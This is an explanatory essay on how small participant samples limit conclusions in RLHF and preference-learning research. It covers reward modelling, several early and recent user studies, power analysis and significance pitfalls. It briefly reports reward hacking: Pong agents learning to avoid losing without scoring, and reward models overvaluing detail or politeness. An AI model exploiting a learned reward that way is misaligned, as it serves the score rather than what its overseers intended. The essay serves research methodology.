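# How small user studies shape conclusions in human-feedback alignment research

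## What user studies test in human-feedback research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model, which is fitted to human judgments. It belongs to the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers in this area need people to compare outputs so that a model can learn from the comparisons, to try out new ways of supervising models, and to rate finished systems. A user study is an experiment in which recruited people do one of these jobs under conditions the researchers set. Most such studies are small. Those that Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues surveyed in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* generally had fewer than 20 people giving feedback. How much a study of that size can establish depends a good deal on which job the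 participants did.

### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most of what people want from a machine has no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but almost anyone can see whether the egg is scrambled.

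RLHF relies on that ability to recognise a good result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they score many of the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because human grading is slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, more than people can grade by hand.

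Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how a person's choices relate to the scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater (a person who compares or scores outputs) prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

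Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If the rater picks A, the penalty on the reward model is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the rater picks B, it is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. Fitting adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of these penalties over all recorded comparisons. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores (12 and 11 would also give 73%), so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary.

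Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that a rater perceives the true reward of each answer plus some random error, and picks whichever looks larger. The formula follows if the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. Disagreement between raters therefore enters the model as noise around one shared reward. If 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting reward gap is about 1, whether every rater was wavering or 73 firmly preferred A and 27 firmly preferred B. Fitting the model to a large and varied group yields some sort of average preference, but with five raters it yields only the average preference of those five.

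The formula also predicts far fewer errors on easy comparisons than real people make. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. For a gap of 5, this lowers the predicted chance of a correct answer from 99.3% to 94.4%.

A reward model can fit its comparisons well and still be a poor guide for training. For example, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if the preferred answers tend to be detailed or polite, the reward model may score detail and politeness higher everywhere, even where they are irrelevant. Reinforcement learning then pushes the trained model towards whatever scores well. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, agents playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so volleys went on indefinitely.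 Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this.

### The three jobs participants do

When participants supply training feedback, researchers are testing whether a learning method can teach a given behaviour from a given number of comparisons by ordinary people. They often measure the result without considering the participants' opinions of it. In a game, for example, they can use the trained agent's score.

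Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. In studies of these methods, participants judge answers with this help, and researchers measure their accuracy against an answer key. The researchers hope to show that people reach the truth more often with the method than without it. The games in Christiano and colleagues' experiments could not test this, since a rater watching a simulated robot can mostly see how well it is doing.

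Ratings of a finished system support a claim about that system, usually that people like its answers better than another system's. Zeng and colleagues name the win rate as a common measure after RLHF. It is the share of comparisons in which human raters, or a language model acting as judge, favour the new model's answer. Who the raters are matters a lot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI presented InstructGPT, reports using about 40 contractors. The company chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on a labeling task, and kept the team small to keep communication easy. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a second group joined the original labelers to evaluate the final models. This was a sensible precaution, because a model trained to please certain people has an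 advantage when the same people grade it, and a win rate from them alone would be weak evidence of what anyone else prefers.

### Early experiments, and what to count

People trained software agents by reward and punishment long before language models worked well. In an early example, *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let any user of the text-based online world LambdaMOO train a program called Cobot. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, such as proposing a topic or introducing two users, and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people.

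The number of participants affects how far a result might extend to other people, and the number of judgments affects how precisely the study measured the people it had. Neither number shows how the judgments were spread across participants. In Cobot's case, 218 of the 254 users gave 20 or fewer, 15 gave 50 or more, and a single user gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. For that user, Cobot learned a very strong preference and chose one kind of word game 99% of the time. For the vast majority, its learned behaviour stayed close to random. The finding that Cobot could learn what a user liked therefore rests on a handful of the 254 users. Isbell and colleagues expected some users to dominate, so they had Cobot learn a separate reward for each person. Researchers lose that safeguard when they pool all comparisons into one reward model.

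In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) studied how people use a reward signal. Their 18 participants taught a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative messages, which the instructions described as feedback. Fifteen of them rewarded an empty bowl or tray sitting on the shelf. This makes no sense as feedback on anything the robot had done, and Thomaz and colleagues interpreted it as advice about what to do next. On average, about 70% of rewards were positive, and participants favoured praise well before the robot behaved correctly. Eighteen people are sufficient to show that such behaviour is common enough to cause problems for an algorithm built on the assumption that it doesn't happen, but too few to estimate precisely what share of teachers do it.

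*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) came a step closer to modern RLHF. Its agent learned to predict the human's approval and chose whichever action it predicted would earn the most. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and the results come from each person's third attempt, after two practice runs. By the third game of that attempt, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while one earlier program learning without a human had needed some 120 games to reach 50.

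### Christiano and colleagues, and the simulated teacher

Two groups independently introduced the idea of learning from comparisons instead of numerical rewards in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The name RLHF came later. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks. In their experiments, contractors read a description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and marked which clip they preferred. They could also call the pair equal or decline to compare. A typical answer took three to five seconds, so each experiment with real people required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

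Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. On Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

The researchers also trained agents on the same tasks with a simulated teacher, a program that used a known reward function and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On most robotics tasks, human comparisons were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient. On one task they did better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. But each curve for simulated feedback averages three or five training runs, while each curve for human feedback shows a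 single run. On the Hopper task, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. With one run per task, readers cannot separate the general effect of human feedback from the luck of that run or the habits of whoever supplied the feedback.

Some of the feedback came from the authors rather than contractors. An author provided it for two of the robotics tasks because time was short, and the authors taught all the novel behaviours, including a backflip that took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The backflip is good evidence that comparisons can teach a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary person could teach it that quickly.

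Simulated teachers have since become the standard way to test such methods because they cost almost nothing and treat every method the same way. Kaufmann and colleagues regard them as a core part of evaluation, useful for measuring how many comparisons a method needs. But they object to relying on simulated teachers alone, because a program does not get tired, misunderstand the task or disagree with a colleague. Researchers can add artificial mistakes, but only the ones they think of. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method with a simulated teacher on 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and then with 16 people. They call real human feedback essential, citing earlier work in which preference-learning algorithms behaved differently with people than with simulated teachers.

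### Irving and Askell's call for human experiments

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that if people answered every question about their values accurately, the only remaining uncertainty would be in the machine learning. People sometimes answer inaccurately, and only experiments can show how much this matters or what would help. Their main example was debate, an oversight method in which two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge, which would make it an ordinary social science experiment.

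Their informal trials suggest why this needed care. In a debate on a question from theoretical computer science, even the lay judge who had been present throughout sided with the liar. That judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater had no way of noticing. In a second attempt, a judge could ask questions during the debate.

Irving and Askell also listed requirements for a good experimental task. The researchers must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. There should be enough questions, judges and debaters to reach statistical significance, and ideally the task should resemble the scientific or ethical questions that people will one day want AI's help with. They noted that several of these requirements conflict. Realistic questions with known answers are scarce, and experts willing to argue about them are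 expensive to hire.

The conflict is between statistical validity and ecological validity. Statistical validity concerns whether the data support the numerical conclusion, for example whether a difference between two groups is larger than chance would readily produce. Ecological validity is how closely a study's people, tasks and conditions resemble those its conclusion is about. Irving and Askell had prototyped a game in which players argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The game offers an endless supply of questions, which helps with the statistics, but it bears little resemblance to medical advice. Ten debates between doctors would be closer to medical advice but would provide little data.

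Researchers running such an experiment must also decide who sees which condition. In a within-subject design, each participant works both with and without the oversight method, while in a between-subject design, different participants work under each condition. Suppose help raises one judge's accuracy from 60% to 70% and another's from 80% to 90%. A within-subject study finds a gain of 10 points for both. A between-subject study that gives only the weaker judge help compares 70% with 80% and finds a loss of 10 points, while the reverse assignment finds a gain of 30. Random assignment evens out such differences over many participants, but may not with few. Within-subject studies have a different problem, since people learn and tire, and they can't judge the same question afresh a second time. Researchers therefore vary the order of conditions and use different questions in each.

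When Irving and Askell announced the paper, they wrote that OpenAI was hiring full-time social science researchers for this programme. Debate experiments with human judges followed, with people and later language models as debaters. So did sandwiching experiments, which test oversight on tasks where a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. RLHF moved from games into commercial language models. Lambert now describes it as one of several stages of training, alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks where success is verifiable. RLHF is used largely for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, where researchers have no answer key to check the raters against.

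## How many people take part in preference-learning studies

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices between two or more behaviours or answers. For a paper on their own method, Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested the proposed algorithm on anyone except the authors. Of those that did, 41% included non-experts, and none gave enough information about their participants, such as gender, ethnicity or education.

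### The survey of 45 studies

Muslimani and Taylor searched Google for "preference learning", "reinforcement learning from human feedback" and "preference based reinforcement learning". They also looked through papers that cited either the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues or the 2021 paper that introduced PEBBLE, an algorithm that researchers now often use as a baseline. They kept conference, journal and workshop papers but left out preprints, purely theoretical work and anything about large language models.

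Their published list marks 22 of the 45 studies as having human users other than the authors. Nine of those 22 (41%) tested their method with non-experts, which is only a fifth of all the studies. Eighteen of the 22 have a participant count, ranging from 4 to 143 with a median of 19. The list has no count for the other four, including Christiano and colleagues' paper.

One 2023 paper appears on the list twice, once with 40 human users and once with none. Without the duplicate there are 44 papers, and either 21 or 22 of them used outside participants, so "fewer than half" may be exactly half. The duplicate barely affects the argument. The exclusion of language models matters more, because the survey covers research on robots, games and simulated control but not the rater pools that companies hire to train chatbots.

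The robotics studies on the list were not noticeably larger than the others, although researchers in human-robot interaction routinely run experiments with people. Thirteen of the 18 studies with a known count appeared in robotics conferences or journals, and their median is 18 participants, against 20 for the other five. The only two from publications devoted to human-robot interaction had 32 and 15 participants. These figures cover only preference-learning work, which may not be typical of human-robot interaction as a whole.

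### Five studies

Participants' tasks differed between studies, which the median of 19 participants doesn't show. Five studies from 2022 to 2026 illustrate the range. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) trained a reward model on earlier tasks so that it would need fewer comparisons on a new one. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) asked people to compare clips from a stored dataset, so the agent never had to act while it was learning. Muslimani and Taylor's method, SDP, begins training the reward model before anyone answers a question by assigning the lowest possible reward to a batch of poor behaviour, such as random movement.

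The two most recent studies changed what people are asked to do. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presented an interface for comparing groups of clips instead of pairs. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) had people rate one clip at a time and proposed R4, a new way of fitting a reward model to the ratings.

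| Study | Task (all simulated) | Participants | Comparison | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh | Move an arm to a target | 4, all familiar with the field | Pre-trained reward model against PEBBLE | The new method did better for all four users |
| Shin and colleagues | Steer a ball to a goal in a maze; make it circle an open space | 6 | Questions chosen by an algorithm against random questions | People can teach both behaviours, and chosen questions work best |
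| Muslimani and Taylor | Swing up a pendulum (7 people); swing up a pole on a cart (12 people) | 16, of whom 3 did both tasks | SDP against PEBBLE | SDP is significantly better on both tasks and usable by diverse non-experts |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 10 experts | Group comparison against pairs | More preferences in the same time, and better agents in 7 of 10 sessions |
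| Kharyal and colleagues | Move an arm to a target (7 people); hop forward (6 people) | 8, of whom 5 did both tasks | R4 against an earlier rating-based method | R4 learns faster and scores higher on both tasks |

Results can depend on even fewer people than these counts suggest. Most of Hejna and Sadigh's results with human feedback come from a single expert, who trained agents on four tasks. The other three users took part only in the arm task, where all four users trained one agent with each method, giving 48 answers per agent. The new method did better for all four users. If the methods were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of one of them doing better for all four. Hejna and Sadigh also observed that their method performed well until fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the task's true reward, but that threshold is based on four agents, one per user.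 Their best-known figure, a twentyfold reduction in the number of comparisons, comes from a simulated teacher.

### Seven wins out of ten

Kompatscher and colleagues recruited ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. Participants spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each interface, and the researchers varied which came first. The new interface produced the better agent for seven of the ten.

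A sign test shows how surprising that is. If the two interfaces were equally good, each participant's result would be like a coin toss, and the chance of seven or more wins for the new one would be

$$P(X \ge 7) = \frac{\binom{10}{7}+\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{120+45+10+1}{1024} \approx 0.17$$

The two-sided p-value also counts equally lopsided results in favour of the old interface, so it is twice this, or 0.34, which is well above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 35% to 93%. At a true rate of 35%, seven or more wins would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and at 93%, seven or fewer would be equally rare. The result is therefore compatible with a new interface that loses to the old one for nearly two people in three, or one that almost always wins.

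The sign test ignores the size of each win, and the averages look better for the new interface. Its agents earned a mean reward of 1,043, against 648 for pairs, a gain of 61%. But one person's session raised the mean considerably, earning over 2,500, nearly a quarter of the total for all ten. That person also had the second-best score with the old interface, which suggests that personal skill explains some of the success. Kompatscher and colleagues wrote that their sample was too small to claim statistical significance for the difference in reward.

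The evidence that the new interface collects more preferences was firmer. Nine of the ten participants supplied more preferences in the same time (p ≈ 0.02 by the same test), and the average increase was 87%. However, the software turns one decision into several preferences. If a user prefers a group of five clips to a group of three, the software records five pairs. Some of the increase therefore comes from how the software counts preferences, and the participants did not necessarily make more separate judgments.

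The abstract leads with a 69% improvement in the trained agents, a result that comes from simulated users. The simulated user of the new interface chose which groups to compare using their true rewards, on the assumption that a person exploring the display could find equally useful comparisons. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave every simulated user the same number of preferences, the new interface's advantage over pairwise comparison was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.08). Someone who reads only the abstract could easily assume the 69% improvement came from human users.

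### A clearer result from eight people

A small study can still give a clear answer if the difference is large and the comparison is tightly controlled. Kharyal and colleagues fitted R4 and an earlier method to the same ratings, 100 per participant on each task, so a careless or eccentric participant affected both methods. On the hopping task, agents trained with R4 reached a mean score of 1,410, against 724 for the earlier method. The differences in final score and learning speed were significant on both tasks (all p < 0.006).

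Seven people took part in the arm task, but the published means, standard deviations and test statistics are consistent with a test that used five observations per method. The difference between methods on that task is large enough that two more observations would probably not overturn the result. So there is good evidence that R4 makes better use of these participants' ratings on these tasks.

The same study offers much weaker evidence that rating is easy work. Participants reported an average workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but at most five people answered the questionnaire, because the researchers added it after three had finished. None of those who answered tried pairwise comparison in the study, so the figure has no baseline.

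### Sixteen people and "no significant differences"

Muslimani and Taylor collected the participant information they had found missing elsewhere. Nine of their 16 participants were men and seven were women. Twelve had a background in AI or machine learning, one worked in another part of computer science, and three came from outside the field. Three had no degree, and three were aged 50 to 70.

The researchers then compared how well SDP worked for different groups and found no significant differences by gender, age, education or computer science background. They described this as encouraging for real-world use, "highlighting its usability for non-expert users across diverse demographics".

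That conclusion asks too much of the data. A test that finds no significant difference is reassuring only if it would probably have detected a difference large enough to matter. On the cart-and-pole task, Muslimani and Taylor measured learning by the area under each agent's learning curve, which rewards both speed and final performance. Agents trained by men averaged 11,770 ± 1,670 and agents trained by women 8,720 ± 3,185, where the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The men's average is 35% higher. A rough interval for the difference is

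$$3{,}050 \pm \sqrt{1{,}670^2 + 3{,}185^2} \approx 3{,}050 \pm 3{,}600$$

On this task, men's agents might really do anywhere from about 6% worse to 76% better than women's. There may well be no difference, but this study could not rule out a big one.

On the same task, agents trained by people with degrees averaged 11,045 and those trained by people without degrees averaged 6,248, yet the reported p-value is 0.79, which would normally indicate that the two groups were very similar. The pendulum results suggest that the test was one-sided. Splitting the pendulum participants by education gives almost exactly the same two averages as splitting them by computer science background, so the groups were presumably the same people. But the p-values are 0.742 and 0.258, which add up to 1, as happens when someone runs a one-sided test on the same data in each direction.

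If so, the 0.79 probably came from a one-sided test of whether people *without* degrees did better, which could not have detected the gap that actually appeared. A two-sided test would give about 0.41, which is still not significant, as expected with so few people in one group, but is far less reassuring. Because the groups overlap, the pendulum data also cannot separate the effect of education from that of a technical background.

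Muslimani and Taylor declined to compare racial groups because some had only one participant, which made the comparison less meaningful. Comparisons involving groups of three have much the same problem. The main comparison, between SDP and PEBBLE, is better supported. Participants supplied preferences for both, and on each task SDP was significantly better in either final performance or the area under the curve. This is useful evidence about SDP with mostly technical users. The three participants from outside computer science show that such people can at least take part.

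### Simulated teachers and people

These studies are small partly because researchers can get comparisons from a simulated teacher much more easily than from people. In one of Muslimani and Taylor's simulated tasks, a robot arm uses a hammer, and each training run took 7,500 simulated comparisons. They tested four algorithms with and without their method, SDP, five times each, for a total of 40 runs and 300,000 comparisons. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported, people would have needed between 250 and 420 hours for this task alone, and there were eight others. For their human study, Muslimani and Taylor deliberately chose tasks that an agent can learn from 40 or 48 comparisons, so their evidence from people covers only the easier tasks that SDP is meant for.

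Because a simulated teacher's true reward is known, the researcher can also tell whether a failure came from wrong answers or from the learning algorithm, which is often hard to do with a human teacher. These are good reasons to begin with simulation, but they don't show whether the method that performs best there would also perform best with people.

Unlike a person, a simulated teacher that reads off the true reward can compare any two clips, however similar. Many algorithms train several copies of the reward model and ask about the clips on which the copies disagree most, since those answers should be the most informative. Hejna and Sadigh found that clips chosen this way often looked identical to a person, a problem that tests with such a simulated teacher would not have revealed. To make their method work with people, they let users skip questions, mixed in more random ones and let the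 agent train for longer between rounds of feedback.

Shin and colleagues' pilot study tested the same technique. With simulated answers on the maze task, questions chosen by disagreement scored 86 and random questions scored 72, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is training on the true reward. With the answers of all six participants pooled, chosen questions scored 122.6 and random questions 122.5 on the task's original scale, or about 87 each on the 0-to-100 scale. When participants were considered individually, random questions did better for four of the six, and chosen questions led by only 0.01 for one of the other two. Shin and colleagues wrote that chosen questions performed best, "similar to our simulation results", but a lead of 0.1 in the pooled results is too small to rank the two approaches.

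Their explanation for the missing advantage is that the algorithm had far fewer questions to choose from. The software could not retrain its reward models quickly enough between questions, so each participant answered 100 random questions in advance, and the algorithm picked 15 of those instead of choosing from the full dataset. Their pilot therefore changed both the pool of questions and the teacher, and either could be responsible. The simulated scores are also averages of only three runs, so some of the original advantage may have been luck.

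Other studies have found smaller gaps between training with simulated teachers and training with people. Kharyal and colleagues found that their participants behaved quite unlike a simulated rater. They used from 4 to 12 rating levels, gave some levels to only a single clip, and often rated clips differently when the true rewards were similar. Yet agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. Muslimani and Taylor found that SDP performed consistently with human and simulated teachers on the cart-and-pole task, and suggested that their other simulated results would also hold with people. This is plausible for similar tasks, but one simple task is weak evidence that it is true of the hammer task, which needs more than 150 times as many comparisons.

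A method can perform well with both simulated and human teachers and still lose its advantage over a rival when the teacher changes, so the discrepancies that Muslimani and Taylor cite between simulated and human feedback matter. Their source is a 2024 paper by Metcalf and colleagues, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning? It's Complicated*, for which the survey records 50 human users, more than twice the median. If the ranking of algorithms can depend on the teacher, a simulated comparison gives researchers a reason to run one with humans but cannot replace it.

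The human studies may also understate the problem, because researchers often tell participants what to prefer. Kompatscher and colleagues told theirs to favour the robot that moved further to the right, and to use height as a tiebreaker. Muslimani and Taylor advised theirs to choose the clip in which the pole swung higher. Both teams then scored the agents with the task's own reward function. Participants in such studies act as an imperfect version of the simulated teacher, and the results show how well people can pass on a goal that somebody has already written down. Shin and colleagues came a little closer to the intended use. They also picked the goal, but all six of their participants taught the ball to circle the open space counter-clockwise even though no clip in the dataset contained a full circle.

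## What a small sample can and cannot show

Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the difference researchers are trying to detect. Six people were enough to distinguish between two learning methods on Kharyal and colleagues' hopping task, because agents trained with one method scored nearly twice as high as those trained with the other. When raters compare two language models that are almost equally good, several hundred judgments can be too few.

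### How many judgments a comparison needs

Suppose raters compare answers from an old and a new model, and each judgment favours the new one with probability $0.5 + d$. The margin $d$ is zero if raters have no overall preference, and 0.05 if they choose the new model 55% of the time. After $n$ independent judgments, the observed win rate varies around the true one with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

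because $p(1-p)$ is close to a quarter whenever $p$ is near a half. At the 5% significance level, researchers call the result significant if the observed rate is more than 1.960 standard errors from 0.5 in either direction. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 90% power, the true margin must lie another 1.282 standard errors beyond the threshold, since 90% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.282 standard deviations below its centre. So $d$ must equal 3.242 standard errors, which gives

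$$n \approx \frac{(1.960+1.282)^2}{4d^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{d^2}$$

A margin of 0.10 therefore requires 263 judgments, and halving it to 0.05 quadruples the number to 1,052. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examines whether language models favour their own medical answers when they act as judges, reports a similar calculation, in which telling a 65% win rate from 50% takes about 114 observations. The formula here gives 117. All these figures hold only for independent judgments, and more are needed when each rater supplies many.

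Many researchers settle for 80% power, which reduces the required sample sizes by about a quarter. *Power to Detect What?* (Giner-Sorolla, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) traces this convention to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, whose intuition was that false positives are four times as bad for science as false negatives. With a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio allows a 20% chance of missing a real effect.

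Budgets often limit sample size. Lakens (2022), in *Sample Size Justification*, lists limited resources among six possible justifications for a sample. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues advise researchers with limited resources to calculate and report the smallest effect they could reliably detect, instead of pretending that they had planned the sample size. With 50 judgments and 90% power, the smallest detectable win rate is about 73%, a margin of 0.23 above an even split. With ten participants who each count as one win or loss, a sign test needs at least nine wins for a significant result (Kompatscher and colleagues' interface had seven). A study of that size has 90% power only if the new method works better for about 95% of people.

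### Why significant results exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. If the true win rate is 55% and researchers collect 50 judgments, the standard error is about 0.071, and a result is significant only if the observed win rate differs from 50% by at least 1.96 × 0.071, or about 13.9 percentage points. That is nearly three times the true margin of 5 points. The power is about 11%, so most such studies will miss the difference, and the few that detect it must overstate it.

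The exaggeration shrinks quickly as the true preference gets stronger. The figures below use the same approximation as the formula.

| True win rate | Judgments for 90% power | Power with 50 judgments | Average exaggeration of the margin in significant results (50 judgments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,052 | 11% | 3.4 times |
| 60% | 263 | 29% | 1.8 times |
| 65% | 117 | 56% | 1.3 times |
| 70% | 66 | 81% | 1.1 times |

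Statistically significant results from small studies tend to overestimate the effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls an overestimate of the effect's size a Type M (magnitude) error and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. It found that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%. With 50 judgments and a true preference rate of 55% for the better model, about one significant result in 29 would favour the worse model.

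Their main illustration comes from a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48% for other parents. The difference of 8 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction and would overstate the difference about eightfold on average. Even a sample of nearly 3,000 was far too small to estimate an effect of that size reliably.

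*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a fallacy to conclude that an effect must be strong because it showed up even in a small study. Small samples and noisy measurements also help chance results reach statistical significance. Suppose 100 teams each test a new model with 50 judgments. Twenty of the models have a true win rate of 55%, and the other 80 are no different from the old one. About two of the 20 will produce a significant result, and so will about four of the 80, so only a third of the significant results reflect a real difference. With 1,052 judgments per team, 18 out of 22 significant results would reflect a real difference.

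Surveys of neighbouring fields suggest that these problems are common. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (Groß, 2020) analysed 431 statistical tests from a review of 146 user studies. Many had low power, and Groß found signs of publication bias and of inflated effects where power was low. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) concludes that underpowered experiments are widespread in natural language processing research, and that statistically significant improvements from small samples are likely to exaggerate the true difference or even get its direction wrong.

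Some statisticians accept the warning but dislike Gelman and Carlin's way of expressing it. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Lakens and colleagues, recommends simpler aids such as the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant (0.139 in the example above). In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), Lakens also pointed out that Gelman seldom uses these error calculations himself. Gelman replied that they are meant for research that selects results by significance, which his own applied work rarely does, and that he still recommends them to others. The critical effect size is easier for readers of a finished study to use because it requires no guess about the true effect. Estimating the likely exaggeration requires such a guess, and the estimate will be poor if the guess is.

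### How close real comparisons are

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the power formula to Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Lee discarded ties and used the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgments each. In 17.6% of these pairs, the margin was 0.10 or less. The median margin in that group was 0.072, and detecting a margin of that size with 90% power would take about 506 judgments.

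The 17.6% is six of the 34 pairs. Even if the 34 were a random sample of all model comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the share would be roughly 7% to 35%. According to Lee's abstract, most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgments than researchers typically collect, but the median pair in the Arena data had a margin of 0.32 and needed only 26 judgments. Lee attributes this to selection, since clear-cut comparisons tend to attract more votes. Lee may well be right, in which case near-ties are more common than six in 34, but these data cannot show how much more common.

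Lee also compared the Arena with MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied less from question to question on MT-Bench, and differences were generally easier to detect with the same number of judgments. This helps a small study, although a fixed list covers less of what people ask a chatbot. MT-Bench still produced near-ties. Three of its 15 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and the median margin of those three implied that 1,878 judgments would be needed to detect a difference.

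Lee suggests planning a new study by collecting a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting the observed margin into the formula. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, so the full study needs about 731 judgments. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, 66 judgments would be enough. If it is 50%, there is no difference to detect, and if it is 42%, the new model is worse. A pilot of this size can identify a very large difference, but researchers can't use it to determine whether they need 300 judgments or 3,000.

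Pilots are also biased if researchers continue only when the result is encouraging, which Albers and Lakens (2018) call follow-up bias in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*. Suppose the true win rate is 55%, and a team with a budget of 500 judgments goes ahead only if its pilot of 50 suggests that 500 will be enough. The pilot meets this condition if at least 29 of its 50 judgments favour the new model, which happens nearly 40% of the time. The sample size given by the formula is then at most 411 judgments, and the real power is at most 53%. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, makes a similar objection to planning a replication around a published effect, since large estimates are also more likely to be published.

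A better starting point for planning a study is the smallest difference that would change a decision. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues recommend planning applied research around effects large enough to justify putting the findings into practice. Gelman and Carlin warn that an effect chosen for its importance may be larger than the true one, which leaves the study underpowered. This is a bigger problem when a team wants to estimate the difference between two models than when it only needs to choose one, because a team that would ignore a margin of 0.02 loses little by failing to detect it.

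### Null results and equivalence

When a comparison is not significant, researchers often write that there was no difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature in *Beyond “non-significant” results*. There may be no meaningful difference, or there may be one that the sample was too small or too noisy to reveal. They recommend two one-sided tests, a procedure that can tell these cases apart.

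Researchers first choose the largest difference they consider unimportant, say 5 percentage points. They then test whether the true win rate is above 45% and, separately, whether it is below 55%. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the models are equivalent within 5 points. Equivalently, they can check that the 90% confidence interval for the win rate lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

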